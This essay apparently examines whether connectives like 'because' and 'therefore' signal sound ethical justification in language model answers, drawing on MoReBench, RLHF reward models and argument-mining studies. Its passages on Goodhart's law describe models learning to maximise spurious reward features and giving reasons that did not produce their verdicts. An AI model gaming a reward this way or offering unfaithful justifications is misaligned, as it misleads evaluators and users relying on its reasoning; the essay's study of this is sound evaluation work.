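# Discourse connectives and other surface markers as signs of good ethical justification in language model outputs

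## What it would mean for a marker to track moral justification

Discourse connectives are words such as "because", "therefore" and "however" that show how one piece of text relates to another. Large language models use them when explaining a moral verdict, along with softening words such as "perhaps" and layout such as numbered points. A reader, or a program that scores the model's answers, may take these markers as a sign that the advice is well reasoned, and developers can use such scores to train the next model. How much trust the markers deserve depends on how closely they correlate with the quality of the reasons.

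### One dilemma, four justifications

A nurse sees a colleague give a patient twice the prescribed dose of a blood thinner. The patient looks well. The colleague asks her to keep quiet, and she promises she will. An hour later she wonders whether to tell the doctor on duty. The four answers below all give the same verdict.

| | With connectives | Without connectives |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The nurse should tell the doctor, because the patient is still at risk of bleeding and nobody will watch for it without knowing about the double dose. A promise to a colleague matters; however, it matters less than a patient's life, so it does not bind her here. | The nurse should tell the doctor. The patient is still at risk of bleeding; nobody will watch for it without knowing about the double dose. A promise to a colleague matters less than a patient's life. |
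| Unsound | The nurse should tell the doctor, because honest nurses report errors. Her colleague did ask for silence; however, he made a mistake, and therefore a promise to him does not bind her. | The nurse should tell the doctor. Honest nurses report errors. Her colleague made a mistake; a promise to him does not bind her. |

The sound answers identify a danger that her silence would prolong and weigh it against her promise. The unsound ones never mention the patient. They rest on the assumptions that honesty requires reporting, which is the point in dispute for someone who has made a promise, and that people who make mistakes lose their claim to have promises kept. A program that counts "because", "however", "so" and "therefore" finds three in each answer on the left and none in either answer on the right, so its count doesn't distinguish the sound answer from the unsound one in either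 column.

The connectives still help the reader. In the sound answer, "however" shows that the promise was considered and outweighed; without the word, the reader has to work this out. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a study of what language models infer from connectives, describes them as words that mark the relation between two stretches of text, often unambiguously. But the writer asserts that relation and can be wrong, as in the unsound answer, where "therefore" clearly signals an inference, but a bad one.

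A surface marker is any feature of wording or layout that a program can count without interpreting the argument. Connectives are one kind. Hedges, another kind, are words or phrases such as "may", "perhaps" or "I think" that weaken the writer's commitment to a claim. A text's justification is the set of reasons it offers for its verdict, as distinct from the verdict itself and the process that produced it. A proxy is something easy to measure that people use in place of what they want to know, such as a count of connectives used to grade justifications.

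Deciding which words to count as hedges is not simple. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) considered "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as possible hedges in a collection of about 164,000 explanations, some 15 million words. A manual check of 200 occurrences found no true hedges. About two thirds were plain assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest called a feeling reasonable. Counting these words as hedges would have misread verdicts as uncertainty. The study also left out "however" and "although" because it treated them as organising text, not expressing a stance. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), which also examines moral text, includes contrastive connectives among its markers of qualification, so two findings about "hedging" may concern different words.

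### Three things that "tracking" can mean

Someone who says that connectives track good justification may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that, in the text people and models ordinarily produce, passages with more connectives tend to be better justified. This could easily be true, since people who have thought the nurse's problem through may also write "because" a lot. To test for this correlation, a researcher needs a sample of ordinary answers and a trustworthy rating of how well each is justified.

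A stronger claim is that connectives add information beyond length and topic. Longer answers have more room for both reasons and the word "because", so length alone could produce a correlation between connectives and quality. Topic could too, since a dilemma with two serious duties tends to elicit "however", and raters may prefer answers to richer dilemmas. Testing the claim requires checking whether connectives still correlate with quality among answers of similar length to the same question.

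*MoReBench* (2025) scores models on 1,000 moral dilemmas, using criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so the benchmark has a second score, which multiplies the ordinary one by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. In three families of models (Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3), the smallest model came first on the ordinary score, but the largest came first after the correction. The correction is blunt, since it halves the score of an answer twice as long even if every added sentence is useful. Still, the reversal is a reason for caution about connective counts, which also grow with length.

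The strongest claim is that the marker still tracks quality once writers or models are rewarded for using it. A student who learns that essays with "therefore" get higher marks can add the word with almost no effort. A minute's editing can add connectives to the unsound answer without making it sound, which would require noticing the patient. Evidence for this claim has to come from text written after the reward is in place, and the researcher has to measure quality by some means other than the rewarded score.

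A marker's correlation with good moral justification may still disappear after controlling for length and topic, or once models are rewarded for using the marker. Passing the length and topic test doesn't show that the correlation would hold under such rewards, because that test also uses text whose writers had no reason to pad it with markers.

### How preferences become a training signal

Developers use rewards to train language models. A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the training that follows into three steps. First, developers train the model on example answers so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing the text. Second, they collect preference data, in which people compare answers to the same question and choose the better one, and use it to train a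 reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number. Third, the original model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual way to fit a reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

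P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two outputs have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output about a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Such data usually record which answer won but not why. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Suppose a rater sees only the two unsound answers to the nurse's question and picks the one with connectives because it reads more smoothly. That is a fair choice, but it enters the data as a win for "because", "however" and "therefore", since the two answers differ in little else. If the rater instead compared the sound answer without connectives to the unsound one with them, and chose well, the result would count against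 connectives. What the reward model learns about connectives depends on the mix of such pairs, which nobody designs with connectives in mind.

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often use a judge model, which is a language model that scores or compares answers according to written instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions in which the judge is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order and length of the two answers. The instructions contain no similar warning about connectives or confident phrasing, and no requirement to check whether the conclusion follows from the reasons.

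A rubric breaks the judgment into a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge model assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results into one reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used such rubrics to train models on tasks that lack a checkable answer. In the nurse's case, a rubric might give three points for noting that the patient is still in danger and two for weighing the promise. Both sound answers would get all five points and the unsound ones would get none, whatever connectives they used.

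Some criteria, however, are less tied to content. One rubric in Lambert's book, for a request to plan a museum exhibit, includes criteria for good organisation and a consistent style and format, as well as for naming exactly five artefacts. In *MoReBench*, about 13 per cent of the criteria come under "clear process", meaning reasoning that is explicit, systematic and well supported. A careless judge might see "because" and "therefore" and give the unsound answer with connectives credit for clear process, though a careful judge would not.

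### Goodhart's law

Reward models, judge models and rubric scores are all proxies for what developers want. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. This known weakness of proxies is usually summarized as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that preference training builds this problem into the learning algorithm, because it treats an estimated score as if it were the goal. They point to a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a stronger reward model stood in for true quality. As training went on, the proxy score being optimized kept rising, but the stronger model's score peaked and then fell.

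*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an invented example to show how a good correlation can coexist with a bad result. In it, a model can give three answers to a question, and the reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent a spurious feature.

| Answer | Share of ordinary output | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
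| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In ordinary output, the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, because answer A beats answer B on both and C is rare. But C has the highest reward and the lowest quality, so a model that learned to maximise the reward would always give C, and average quality would drop from 0.74 to 0.40. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which partly limits this effect.

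The figures show only that this can happen. Experiments are needed to show whether it does happen with the wording of moral arguments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) found that a model trained on judgments of its own moral arguments adopted the style of language those judgments rewarded.

### Why moral text is a hard case

In mathematics and programming, developers can often compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code. A fluent derivation that ends in the wrong number gets no credit, even if it uses "therefore" many times. The check does not prove that the reasoning was good, but it limits how much wording alone can raise a score.

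Moral questions seldom allow this. Henselmans and colleagues start from the observation that people cannot check morally charged decisions against an answer key, so an evaluator has to tell a real argument from a plausible rationalisation. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues addressed part of this problem with formal logic. They took 185 candidate dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic solver to test whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 passed. The solver could confirm that a conflict existed, but its encoding could not express that one duty outweighs another. Their example of what it leaves out is whether preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, which is very close to the nurse's question.

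The common way to avoid this difficulty is to grade the reasons and not the verdict. Some evidence suggests that this can work. For 30 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas, one group of experts wrote strong reasoning for one conclusion and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the rubrics, a difference well within chance. With only 30 cases, a small bias could have gone unnoticed, but the rubrics did not clearly favour one side.

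Even a rubric written by experts is not a definitive standard for moral reasoning. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used the *MoReBench* data to compare criteria written by philosophers with model-written criteria that made the same moral point. The same responses met the philosophers' versions less often. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44 per cent of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, even though the reasoning being assessed had not changed.

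Even the modest claim that connectives correlate with good moral justification is harder to test than it seems, because the test needs a measure of good justification, and in moral text that measure is nearly always the opinion of a person or a judge model. If the rater favours answers that contain "because" and "therefore", the connectives will correlate with the ratings whether or not they are related to the quality of the reasons.

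## What makes an ethical justification good

Testing whether "because" and "however" accompany good reasons requires a standard for good reasons that doesn't depend on those words. Argumentation theory, the study of how people support and criticise claims, provides a general standard. Moral justifications must meet further requirements, and researchers have tried to turn both the general standard and these requirements into scores.

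### Govier's three conditions

The philosopher Trudy Govier, in the textbook *A Practical Study of Argument*, calls an argument cogent when its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Premises are acceptable when the audience has good reason to believe them, relevant when they count in favour of the conclusion, and sufficient when together they give enough grounds for it. An argument that fails one of these conditions isn't cogent, however well it meets the others.

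The unsound answer to the nurse fails all three. "Honest nurses report errors" assumes the point in dispute, so it is not acceptable. "He made a mistake" is true but barely relevant to whether a promise to him binds her. Even if a reader granted both premises, they would not be sufficient, since neither concerns the patient. The sound answer starts from a danger that a pharmacist could confirm and that plainly counts in favour of telling the doctor. Its sufficiency is more debatable, because it doesn't consider whether the nurse should first press her colleague to report himself.

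Connectives relate to only some of these conditions. A writer who uses "because" identifies a premise and presents it as relevant, and one who uses "therefore" presents the grounds as sufficient. Neither word indicates whether the premise is acceptable. Hedges change the conclusion itself. "The nurse should probably tell the doctor" needs less support than "the nurse must tell the doctor", so adding "probably" can make an argument cogent. But counting hedges doesn't show whether each one suits the strength of the reasons.

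### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

Cogency is one of several things people mean when they call an argument good. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth et al., 2017) sorts the many existing accounts into three main dimensions, with eleven finer ones beneath them and a rating of overall quality above. Annotators then rated 320 online debate arguments on all fifteen.

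| Main dimension | What it concerns | Finer dimensions | What a marker could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical (cogency) | Whether the premises support the conclusion | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises | Which sentences the reader takes as premises; how strong the conclusion is |
| Rhetorical (effectiveness) | Whether the argument persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement | Clarity and arrangement directly, and credibility through tone |
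| Dialectical (reasonableness) | Whether the argument helps to resolve the issue | Acceptability and relevance to the wider debate; adequate rebuttal of counterarguments | How easily the reader finds the counterarguments |

Markers most directly affect rhetorical quality. Adding "because" to a sound but choppy answer can improve it by making it clearer, but doesn't make it more cogent. Graders go wrong when they treat clarity as evidence of cogency.

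The dialectical row is less simple. Writers often introduce an objection with "however" or "although", so these words may help a program find passages that deal with counterarguments. But the unsound answer also raises the colleague's request, then uses "however" to dismiss it for a bad reason. The sound answer without connectives still weighs the promise against the patient's life. Evaluators can test a rebuttal more directly by asking critical questions about it, such as whether a less harmful option exists.

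### What moral justification needs besides

A writer can't give relevant premises without noticing what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) divides moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, saying why each one matters, combining the reasons into an overall judgment, and recognising what further information would help. In the nurse's case, the features include the patient's risk, the promise and the consequences for the colleague. It would also help to know what other drugs the patient takes and how long the double dose will stay active.

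Explaining why a feature matters requires a principle. The fact that a patient may bleed supports a verdict about what the nurse ought to do only when combined with a principle, such as that people who know of a serious danger to someone in their care should act on it. Writers often leave the principle out, and a sentence with "because" reads just as smoothly when no defensible principle connects the fact to the verdict. This is one reason to use argument reconstruction, in which an analyst writes out the premises and conclusion separately from the original wording.

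A principle also commits its holder to verdicts in other cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. It lists consistency across morally similar situations among the marks of a reasonable agent. If the patient's safety outweighs the promise when the colleague is a stranger, it should also outweigh it when he is a friend, unless the answer gives a reason for the difference. A single answer can't demonstrate this consistency, however well it is written. Of the 69 papers, 28 assessed consistency and only 3 assessed whether models recognise that they need more information.

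Kilov and colleagues compared people and models on their five tasks in two experiments. In each, nearly 600 lay raters saw pairs of answers to the same scenario and chose the better one for each task. The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published work, with answers from six language models and from members of the public. On these, no model did significantly worse than the public at any task, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features.

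The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded wording, and added answers from professional philosophers. This time three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. The differences were modest in both experiments. By the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, GPT-4o had a 58 per cent chance of beating the public's answer on the published scenarios, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 41 per cent chance on the new ones.

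An appendix to an earlier version of the work, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), suggests why published scenarios may be easier. Scenario writers keep only the details that matter, choose verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a choice between two options. A model can then find its reasons by repeating the question. The nurse's dilemma is easier in the same way, since almost every sentence in it is relevant, whereas on a real ward the double dose would be one event in a busy shift. The experiments don't isolate this effect, because the new scenarios were also absent from the models' training data and had been rewritten by GPT-4o, one of the models tested.

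Explaining why each feature matters is the task closest to the use of "because", and the raters saw almost no differences in how well it was done. Only GPT-4o was rated above the public on the published scenarios, and no one was on the new ones. The reasons may have been about equally good, or the raters may have been unable to tell better reasons from worse.

The philosophers' results raise the same doubt, because raters did not prefer their answers to the public's on any task. The comparison favored the public somewhat, since the researchers picked the best answer from each group for each scenario and had more public answers to choose from. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style between human and model answers may have influenced the raters.

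### Turning the standard into criteria

*MoReBench* uses a checklist instead of an overall impression. Its developers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. They wrote 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each scenario's set. Each criterion has a weight between +3, for something whose absence makes a response fundamentally flawed, and −3, for an error that makes the response harmful or invalidates its reasoning.

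About 39 per cent of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, and 24 per cent concern "logical process", meaning how a response weighs those considerations to reach a conclusion. The rest cover helpful outcomes, clear process and avoiding harmful advice.

One scenario describes a climbing team in the Himalayas. Its physiologist hopes to collect data that could help treat people short of oxygen, but the most reliable climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric gives three points for considering that sickness in the strongest climber could signal danger for the others, and another three for explaining how the reasoning justifies the conclusion. It deducts three for recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind with the physiologist.

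The checklist is better for detecting considerations than for judging how well a response weighs them. Several of the "logical process" criteria for the climb require only that the response consider a particular consequence, such as the loss of grant funding. The judge model answers yes or no to each criterion, so a response that mentions the funding in passing can get the same credit as one that explains why a life matters more. Even so, *MoReBench* reports that models met fewer than half of the logical-process criteria, compared with more than 80 per cent of those on avoiding harm.

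### What the stress test varied

The developers also checked whether the rubrics could tell good reasoning from bad. Six experts wrote three arguments for each of 30 scenarios, with a target length of about 500 words per argument. The three arguments defended the same randomly assigned conclusion but were written to be of low, medium and high quality. Five other experts wrote the high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion, which produced the averages of 0.53 and 0.55 reported earlier.

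Under the instructions, a low-quality argument was supposed to read like the reasoning of an average middle-school pupil, with a quick decision, missing perspectives and little connection between the considerations and the conclusion. A medium-quality argument was supposed to read like a college student's attempt, with "more sophisticated vocabulary" but fairly superficial reasoning. A high-quality argument was supposed to read like a trained philosopher's analysis, which weighs competing values, justifies its recommendation and uses precise language.

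Scores differed significantly across the three levels, but *Notes on MoReBench*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that medium and high arguments were hard to separate with the rubrics. This comparison matters more for surface markers, because a medium argument written to these instructions already sounds educated. If a rubric doesn't reliably separate it from a philosopher's argument, a high score is weak evidence that the reasoning goes deeper than the wording.

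These arguments hold length and topic fixed, but the instructions changed style and reasoning together. An expert imitating a twelve-year-old would probably write "therefore" less often whatever the reasons, so a correlation between connectives and quality level would be weak evidence that connectives signal good reasoning. A better test would ask the same experts for weak reasoning in polished prose and strong reasoning in plain prose.

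The comparison of opposite conclusions also has a weakness, because its statistical test treated the two sets of arguments as unrelated although both covered the same scenarios. By that test, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance more than half the time even with neutral rubrics (p = 0.56). Comparing the two sides scenario by scenario would usually be more sensitive to bias.

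### Knowing the considerations and using them

Low scores may also reflect the task. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had done, and had a judge model assess how much of the human rubric each one covered. On 100 scenarios, rubrics by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the human content. Ordinary answers from the same models had scored only 68 to 72. Rubrics by four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent, though their answers scored below 60.

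The models evidently know of more considerations than they include in an answer. This is good evidence that they can do the first of Kilov and colleagues' tasks, identifying what matters. It is weaker evidence that they can do the others, because listing considerations doesn't require reconciling them or reaching a verdict. An answer may also be better for leaving out a minor consideration.

When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the human criteria that they judged too specific, the scores of 13 models rose and bunched together between 84 and 92. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can organise moral considerations well in structured dilemmas. The bunching could equally mean that the rewritten criteria were too easy to meet to separate good reasoning from better reasoning. Zhu and Lazar accept that the rubric method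 cannot check for fallacies or for whether a recommendation fits the reasons given.

Among the criteria found on only one side of their comparison, those about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion appeared 816 times in the models' rubrics and 102 times in the philosophers'. Requiring this connection is sensible, but as with the clear-process criteria, a careless judge could reward connectives instead. Developers who let models write the rubrics may get more criteria of this kind.

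### How well the raters agree

A standard is of little use if trained people apply it differently. For *MoReBench*, two experts independently graded whether responses from three models met the criteria in 100 scenarios. Their agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

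If chance would make two graders agree 60 per cent of the time, for example, a kappa of 0.75 means that they agreed 90 per cent of the time. That is high agreement for moral text. But the experts were judging whether a response met a criterion that someone else had written, and they could agree on this while disagreeing about whether the criterion belonged in the rubric. The judge model that does the grading at scale is less dependable, scoring about 76 out of 100 on a measure of how well its decisions matched the experts'.

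Kilov and colleagues gave the lay raters in their experiments no criteria and asked them only which answer did a task better. On average, 72 per cent of the raters chose the more popular answer in the first experiment and 73 per cent in the second. If eight people chose between two answers by tossing coins, the more popular answer would get about 64 per cent of the choices on average, because one side usually gets more than half. The raters therefore agreed more than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin.

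These two results suggest that people agree more about whether a text contains a specified point than about which of two texts reasons better. A researcher testing whether connectives are a sign of good reasoning has to choose between a fairly reliable measure of content and a less reliable measure of the reasoning itself, which is what matters.

### Quality, persuasiveness and faithfulness

The quality, persuasiveness and faithfulness of a justification are easy to confuse. A justification is good if its reasons support the verdict, persuasive if it leads an audience to accept the verdict, and faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict.

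The unsound answer might persuade a nurse who already wanted to report her colleague, and the sound one might not persuade a nurse who fears losing a friend. Wachsmuth and colleagues therefore separated effectiveness from cogency. Lay ratings fall between the two. The raters in Kilov and colleagues' study judged which answer did a task better, not whether it had changed their minds. But an answer that sounds convincing is likely to do well on either question.

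A justification can also be good without being faithful. Suppose a model recommends reporting in every question set in a hospital because its training examples nearly always ended that way. It could still produce the sound answer, including the mention of bleeding. The reasons would be good, but they would not explain why the model reached its verdict. Changing the facts can help test for this. If the doctor already knows about the double dose and is watching the patient, the stated reason for telling the doctor disappears. A model that then gives the same verdict with a new reason was probably not relying on the old one.

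This matters most to people who will depend on the model again. The nurse can judge the reasons she is given whatever produced them, but a hospital that plans to use the model for a year needs to know whether those reasons will guide the model's next verdict. Snoswell and colleagues argue that justifications have value only if they express considerations that would also bind in similar cases. None of their 69 papers tested whether a model's justifications grounded its verdicts. *MoReBench* gets somewhat closer to the process by scoring mainly thinking traces, the text that a model generates before its final answer. But a trace can also misrepresent what led to the verdict, and for closed models the available version is usually a summary.

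*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. Connectives are among the easiest parts of reasoning to imitate because the training text is full of them. The roadmap recommends combining adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, which look for signs of competence. Neither kind can rely on how well reasoned an answer sounds, since a good imitation would sound the same.

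### Whether a neutral standard exists

A pluralist may object that no standard of moral justification is neutral, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a reason as well as about verdicts. For an act utilitarian, who judges an act only by its consequences, the nurse's promise has no moral weight of its own, so a rubric that gives points for weighing it as a duty is biased against act utilitarianism. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the Australian research lab MINT, reports that each benchmark also defines moral competence differently, so the benchmarks lead to different conclusions about models.

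The usual reply is that one can judge the structure of a justification without settling the verdict. *MoReBench* told its experts to keep the rubrics as neutral between moral theories as possible, and told reviewers to remove criteria that rest on claims many moral philosophers reject. The similar scores for opposite conclusions only partly support this reply, because the instructions for high-quality arguments also asked experts not to follow any particular moral theory and to show humility about difficult trade-offs. The test therefore compared opposite conclusions argued in much the same way, and didn't show how strictly utilitarian or strictly Kantian arguments would score.

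The climbing rubric deducts three points for claiming that one option is universally correct. Someone who believes that a leader must never risk a companion's life for research would lose those points for saying so, however well they argued. The rule may also favour hedged answers over firm ones, even when the doubt is unjustified.

Another approach is to specify the ethical theory in advance. *MoReBench-Theory*, a companion set of 150 scenarios, tests how well models reason within one of five named theories, using a rubric written for that theory. Models averaged about 65 per cent on the utilitarian and Kantian versions, but 58 per cent on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 57 per cent on Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from rational bargaining. This approach avoids the charge of favouring one theory, but it can't determine which theory the nurse should use.

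Some failures don't depend on the choice of ethical theory. A utilitarian would fault the unsound answer for ignoring what may happen to the patient, and a Kantian would ask on what principle a person's mistake cancels a promise made to him.

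## Causal and inferential connectives: "because", "so" and "therefore"

A moral justification links reasons to a verdict, and "because", "so" and "therefore" are the usual words for that link. Linguists call a link between two stretches of text a coherence relation. One stretch may, for instance, give the cause or result of the other, or an exception to it. A writer can state the relation with a connective or leave the reader to infer it.

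### How often writers leave the connective out

The Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles, records both explicit and implicit relations between parts of a text. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 Annotation Manual* (Prasad, Miltsakaki and colleagues, 2007) calls a relation explicit if the journalist supplied a connective. It calls a relation implicit if two neighbouring sentences had no connective and the annotators inserted the one that best expressed how they were related. Of the 40,600 entries in that version, 18,459 are explicit and 16,053 are implicit. Most of the rest are pairs in which the second sentence only says more about a person or thing in the first.

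The sound answer without connectives told the nurse to inform the doctor, then mentioned the risk of bleeding in a new sentence. An annotator would insert "because" between the two sentences and record the same relation as in the version that has the word, but a count of connectives would miss that relation.

The treebank's third version added many relations inside sentences. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, by Webber, Prasad and colleagues, lists 16,905 explicit and 6,188 implicit relations within sentences, so the journalists marked about 73 per cent of them with a connective. Between sentences, they marked only about 32 per cent, with 7,330 explicit relations and 15,544 implicit ones. A writer who splits one long sentence into two may therefore drop a "because" while still giving the reason.

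Word counts can also include connectives that don't mark a cause or an inference. *GDTB* (2024), a corpus that covers a wider range of genres, gives the example of "since", which can introduce a cause or a point in time. "So" can introduce a purpose, as in "She told the doctor so he could watch the patient". Counts can also miss phrases such as "which is why", which function as connectives but may not be on a program's list.

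### Three uses of "because"

Even a genuine "because" can express different relations. The linguist Eve Sweetser, in *From Etymology to Pragmatics* (1990), distinguished three.

| Use | Example | What the "because" clause gives |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of an event | The nurse kept quiet because she was afraid of losing a friend. | Her motive |
| Ground for a belief | The colleague must have been tired, because he misread the chart. | Evidence that he was tired |
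| Reason for a speech act | Is the doctor still here? Because the patient needs a blood test. | The speaker's reason for asking |

In the second example, the colleague's tiredness, if anything, caused the misreading of the chart, not the other way round. The third version of the treebank has parallel labels for the three uses. In one of the examples from Webber and colleagues, the writer infers that the nations of southern Africa know how to manage elephants because their herds are thriving, so there too the evidence is an effect of what it supports.

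The causal use of "because" can explain an act without justifying it. If someone asks whether the nurse was right to keep quiet, saying that she was afraid of losing a friend correctly explains why she did it but doesn't show that she was right. Similarly, "Many people would forgive her because they value loyalty" explains an attitude without showing whether it is correct. A model could fill a paragraph with sentences like these, each using "because" correctly, and never give a reason for its verdict.

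When a sentence does give a reason for a verdict, the reason may be what makes the verdict right or evidence that it is right. "The nurse should tell the doctor because the patient may bleed" gives the first kind of reason, and "The nurse should tell the doctor because the hospital's ethics adviser says so" gives the second. If the adviser is reliable, the nurse has good grounds to believe the verdict, but she still doesn't know why it is correct and can't apply it to the next case.

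The treebank's labels would not show which kind of "because" a moral answer contains. According to Webber and colleagues, the ordinary "Reason" label covers reasons, explanations and justifications. A program that reproduced the annotators' labels perfectly could still fail to distinguish a motive from a justification.

### The principle behind "therefore"

Suppose an answer says, "The nurse promised to keep quiet. Therefore she should keep quiet." The premise is factual, but the conclusion contains a "should". David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. The usual remedy is to add a principle that connects the two, and at least three principles could do that here.

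1. *People should always keep their promises.* The conclusion now follows, but the principle is hard to accept. It would require silence even if the patient were bleeding to death.
2. *People should keep their promises unless doing so puts someone in serious danger.* This is more plausible, but the argument now needs another premise, that the nurse's silence endangers nobody. That premise is false.
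3. *A promise is a reason to do what one promised.* Few people would dispute this. It supports only the weaker conclusion that the nurse has a reason to keep quiet, which another reason could outweigh.

The argument fails with each principle, but at a different point. In Govier's terms, the first two versions have an unacceptable premise (a principle in one case, a factual claim in the other), and the third has premises that don't sufficiently support the conclusion. A reader who sees only "therefore" can't tell which version the writer meant, so they don't know what to dispute.

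The opposite argument, "The patient is at risk of bleeding; therefore the nurse should tell the doctor", also relies on an unstated principle, which must hold even though the nurse has promised silence. It also needs the factual premise that the doctor can do something about the danger. These premises are much easier to defend, but both arguments use the same word, "therefore".

Some philosophers deny that an "ought" always needs an extra moral principle. John Searle argued in 1964 that a person who says "I promise" takes on an obligation simply because of what promising is. Critics reply that this argument assumes a commitment to the rules of promising. Even if Searle is right, the obligation holds only if other things are equal, and in the nurse's case they aren't.

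Leaving out a principle isn't a fault in itself, since nobody states every premise and a reader who already accepts the missing one loses nothing. The risk is that a generous reader will think of the best available principle and credit the writer with it. A judge model may do the same.

### Classifiers that relied on the surrounding words

Argument mining is the automatic detection of claims, premises and the relations between them. Connectives help with this, since a sentence that begins with "therefore" is probably a conclusion. Opitz and Frank (2019), in *Dissecting Content and Context in Argumentative Relation Analysis*, tested how heavily a competitive system of the time depended on such clues.

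Opitz and Frank used 402 student essays, 322 for training and 80 for testing. Earlier annotators had marked the claims and premises in these essays without their connectives, so in "Therefore, people should not smoke" the marked unit begins at "people". This meant they could separate the content of each unit from its surroundings, which include the connectives, other nearby words and the unit's position in the paragraph. They trained one classifier on content alone, one on surroundings alone and one on both.

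In the easier task, the classifier labelled one unit as supporting or attacking another. The harder task added a third label for pairs with no relation. The table gives macro F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. For each label, F1 combines the share of true cases the classifier finds with the share of its predictions that are right. The macro average counts rare labels as much as common ones.

| What the classifier saw | Support or attack | Support, attack or neither |
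|---|---|---|
| Content only | 57.3 | 43.4 |
| Surroundings only | 67.0 | 59.3 |
| Both | 69.3 | 56.1 |

Always answering "support" would score 47.8 on the easier task, so the content was of some use. But on both tasks, the classifier that was not given the claims did better than the one given only the claims, and on the harder task it also beat the classifier given everything. Opitz and Frank were not certain why the extra information hurt, but they suggested that the classifier with fewer features was less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training essays.

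They then gave the test units random surroundings, so that a "moreover" might appear where the student had written "however", or removed the surroundings altogether. The ranking reversed, and the content-only classifier did best, by more than 50 points on some labels. This matters when a program compares claims from different documents. In their example, one claim is that legalising marijuana may increase use by teenagers, and the other is that legalisation lets the government set age limits. A person can see that the second answers the first without a "however" between them.

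The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since the classifiers used hand-designed features. Opitz and Frank also concede that shuffling the surroundings is artificial. The results don't show how much of the advantage came from connectives, because the surroundings also include position and neighbouring words.

Connectives were reasonable features for the classifiers to use, because the labels describe how a student's argument is laid out, and a student who writes "therefore" is usually marking that layout. The labels don't record whether the premise is a good reason for the claim.

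Older systems for representing whole sentences also depended on connectives. Li, Allein and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?*, tested nine of these systems on tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Removing connectives raised the error rate overall. Replacing "because" with another connective also raised it, and "but" raised it most.

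Some of this dependence had little to do with how the sentences fitted together. In one set of film reviews, 58 per cent of those containing "instead" were negative and 20 per cent were positive, so a system could use the word to guess the reviewer's opinion without working out how the word connected the reviewer's statements.

### Filling in missing connectives

A system that depends on connectives will perform poorly on texts that contain few of them. Rocha, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2023) found in *Cross-Genre Argument Mining* that discourse markers preceded 73 per cent of the argumentative units in student essays, 44 per cent in a set of short argumentative texts and 15 per cent in hotel reviews. They asked whether language models could add the missing markers.

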